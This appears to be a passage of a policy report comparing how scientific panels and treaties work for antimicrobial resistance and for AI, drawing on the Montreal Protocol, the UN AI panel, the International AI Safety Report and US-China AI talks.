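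The paper also argues that a panel's parent organisation affects which ministry in each country deals with it. By choosing UNEP as host, the Quadripartite may bring environment ministries, which have been the weakest participants, further into work on AMR. The risk is that the panel's reports go to officials who have no authority over hospitals or farms.

*Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on human health* (2025) recommends that panels be independent in governance and financing as well as in science, because a funder may choose the topics even when experts can write freely. GARDP's *Why the IPEA matters now* says the panel should assess evidence and leave negotiation and advocacy to others. It also recommends "living reviews", which researchers update as new studies appear.

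### Disputes over independence, money and use

The first draft of the AMR panel's founding document followed the IPCC in letting a plenary that included governments make decisions. The November 2025 draft let the 30 experts decide instead and made governments observers who could propose topics. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID thought this would protect the science but might leave the panel with too little legitimacy and relevance.

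The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, raised other objections in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025). Under the November draft, the four Quadripartite organisations would run the secretariat, choose the first experts and sit on the expert committee. This would give them influence over a panel that might need to criticise their programmes. The South Centre wanted them to be observers instead. It also asked for open nominations, and the call for experts that Briand announced seems to meet that request.

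Funding could undermine independence in less obvious ways. The draft generally barred donors from tying their gifts to particular work, but let the expert committee make exceptions. It reserved no money for experts or observers from poor countries, although one of the two meetings each year would be in person. A simple majority of members could take decisions, so if travel costs kept fourteen of the thirty experts at home, the other sixteen could still decide. Meetings and documents would be in English only.

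Shafaque, Wallace and colleagues (2025) argue that a panel's work has to be credible, relevant and legitimate, and that these qualities depend on one another. The AMR panel has put credibility first. This is defensible, because line-by-line approval by governments is useful when they are about to negotiate over the text, and no such AMR negotiation is under way. But governments can more easily ignore a report they had no part in writing.

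ReAct suggests using the ministers' conferences to prevent this. Ministers would review progress every two years, examine a few topics in depth, and draw on the panel's findings and TrACSS. The proposal would work better if each government also had to reply in writing to the findings that concern it, since a reply takes little effort and a refusal would at least be visible.

### Why there is no AMR treaty

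Some governments called for a binding treaty at the 2019 ministers' conference. Steven Hoffman, Kevin Outterson and colleagues had argued in 2015 for one such treaty to cover access to antimicrobials, restraint in using them and the development of new ones. Rich countries would get more restraint and surveillance, and poor countries would get drugs and money.

A treaty on antibiotic use would be hard to write. Countries do not know how much use is right for them, so they cannot agree on limits, and many cannot measure what they use. Four organisations (WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH) also share responsibility for the subject, and a treaty made under one might not bind the ministries that work with the others. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Governments negotiated it for more than three years and adopted it in May 2025 without settling how to share the benefits of pathogen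 samples.

### What the ozone treaty had

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual model of a successful treaty. It limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. These gases, mainly CFCs, were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries have since stopped almost all production of the substances the treaty controls.

Cutting CFCs was in the interest of the United States, the largest producer, even if no other country joined the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. A small number of chemical companies made most of the gases, and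 they could develop substitutes.

The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out, by restricting their trade in CFCs with members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions were central to its success. Suppose ten countries can each stop using a product at a cost of 10, and each country that stops provides a benefit of 3 to all ten, itself included. If all ten act, each gains 30, pays 10 and ends 20 better off. A country that drops out while the other nine act gains 27 and pays nothing.

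Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 2, and that members stop trading with outsiders. A country that drops out loses 18 in trade and ends with 9 instead of 20, so it stays in. This works only if enough other countries have joined. With six other members, joining is worth 5 and staying out 6, but with seven, joining is worth 10 and staying out 7. The protocol guarded against starting too small by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

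The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their costs. Governments could tighten the limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and by 1992 rich countries had agreed to stop producing them by 1996. Outsiders could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported higher emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 than declared production could explain. Other researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

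Antibiotics differ on almost every point. Nobody wants to phase them out, many companies make the old ones, and air sampling can't show who is overusing them. A country that cuts its own use gains something from lower resistance at home, but the benefit is uncertain because resistant strains also arrive from abroad.

However, one part of the AMR problem does resemble the CFC problem. Denmark stopped farmers from using antimicrobials to make healthy animals grow faster. The ban cost little, and no patient went without treatment. A narrow protocol could ban that use everywhere, forbid farmers to use last-resort human drugs, and pay poorer countries to adapt. It could also restrict trade in meat from countries that refused. The European Union is already trying only the trade restrictions, under rules that apply from September 2026 to imported meat from animals given antimicrobials for growth.

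Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2020) preferred to borrow from the Paris climate agreement. They proposed some duties for every country, others that vary with a country's means, and national pledges that governments strengthen after regular scientific reviews. This would cover more of the problem than a protocol on farm drugs, but it would share the weakness of the national action plans, which is that countries write their own pledges.

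### The case that a treaty would add little

Hoffman, who had called for an AMR treaty, later led a discouraging study of treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties generally worked, but those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. An average across such different treaties may be a poor guide to any particular one, but it weakens the case for a treaty whose main merit is that it is legally binding.

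The AMR record gives further reason to doubt the case for a treaty. Denmark, the Netherlands and China cut antimicrobial use on farms without one. Cameroon's laboratories need supplies and staff, which a legal duty to have good laboratories would not provide. Other weakest-link problems also call for help rather than compulsion. Negotiating a treaty would also take up years of work by the few officials in each country who know the subject.

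The best argument for a treaty is that it could secure funding. Britain closed the Fleming Fund with a budget decision, and breaking a legal commitment would have been harder, though governments do miss their treaty payments. A treaty with a fund and a trade penalty would therefore be worth having, but one that only turned existing promises into law probably would not. ReAct asks governments to decide whether voluntary commitments can meet the 2024 targets before they consider a binding agreement.

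### Two scientific reports on AI

Governments asked for an AI panel and an AMR panel in the same week of September 2024. In the UN's Global Digital Compact, they promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The AI panel had members about 17 months after governments asked for it, while the AMR panel still had none after 26 months. The AI panel did not have to fit around four existing organisations, and the Secretary-General proposed a single list of experts for the Assembly to approve.

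AI also had a scientific assessment before the UN acted. After the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from people nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report covers misuse, malfunctions, and slower effects on jobs and people's autonomy, so it includes some diffuse risks.

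| Body | Who chooses the experts | What governments do to the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments elect the leaders and nominate authors | Approve the summary line by line | Every 5 to 8 years, plus special reports |
| AMR panel | Open call; the secretariat screens candidates under the 2025 draft | Propose topics | Not yet settled |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with government nominees as advisers | Comment through their nominees | About once a year, with updates |
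| UN AI panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Receive it | Once a year |

The long argument over the AMR panel's mandate is a warning for AI, where two reports now cover much of the same ground. GARDP's advice not to duplicate existing bodies suggests dividing the work. The Safety Report has a track record of assessing what new models can do. The UN panel, whose members the General Assembly appointed, has a better claim to speak about how AI affects people in different countries. The resolution limits the panel to civilian AI, which excludes military uses.

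The UN panel has a weaker link to decisions than the IPCC does. It reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI but make no binding rules. The EU's arrangement is more useful. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model that it suspects of posing a serious risk, and the Office can then investigate and order changes. As with the American rule on gonorrhoea drugs, the experts report to a body that can act. The arrangement would still miss harms that no single model causes.

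The UN panel's rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, which stops a few countries from filling the seats. The AMR dispute suggests that members from poor countries need more than seats. They also need travel money, translation, time away from their jobs and evidence from their own countries. There is little evidence on how people use AI in most of Africa or South Asia. A small research fund attached to the panel could do more for these members than a few extra seats.

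### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The first AI Safety Report was partly out of date before it appeared in January 2025. It covered evidence collected up to early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model with far better test results than earlier models. Bengio added a note about o3 to the report. By October 2025 the team had started publishing short updates between editions because it considered the field to be moving too fast for a yearly publication.

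That judgement is right about what AI models can do. METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing implies a roughly tenfold increase between yearly editions. An IPCC-style cycle and line-by-line approval by governments would both be useless here. Living reviews suit the subject better, along with an agreed list of findings that would prompt an immediate notice, such as a model passing a certain test.

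A yearly report would be frequent enough for the slower diffuse harms, such as loneliness, if it had new data to report. AI still lacks regular surveys and usage figures, and without them more frequent reports will mostly repeat earlier ones.

### Treaties and talks on AI

Unlike AMR, AI already has a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when their public authorities use AI. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention's obligations are general and it has no trade penalty, so the findings of Hoffman, Baral and colleagues give little reason to expect much from it.

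The most important talks on advanced AI are between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement included this agreement.

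Two governments can agree more easily than 193, and nearly all the leading AI developers are in these two countries. The incident channel could help if a shared flaw made AI agents fail in both countries at once. But unwritten promises are even weaker than the Global Action Plan, whose text anyone can quote back to a government. The announcements so far don't cover AI companionship, the replacement of workers or the large volume of AI-generated text. A deal on open-weight models would need both governments, since developers in either country could supply the rest of the world.

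An ozone-style treaty on AI in general would face worse conditions than the Montreal Protocol did in 1987. The United States expected large gains from giving up CFCs even if it acted alone, whereas a country that gave up AI alone would expect to fall behind. AI also has no substitute that offers the same benefits without the risks, and no test comparable to air sampling for CFCs shows what a model is doing on a private computer. The most advanced chips would be easier to monitor than conversations with a model, because only a few companies make them and inspectors could count them.

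Narrow agreements look more promising, as they do for the use of antibiotics to promote growth in farm animals. Governments could agree on a common ID for AI agents. Once several large markets refused agents without one, developers elsewhere would have to comply or lose access, like the countries outside the trade agreement in the example of ten. The same pressure would not slow the replacement of workers by AI, because a country that automates faster than its neighbours gains trade.
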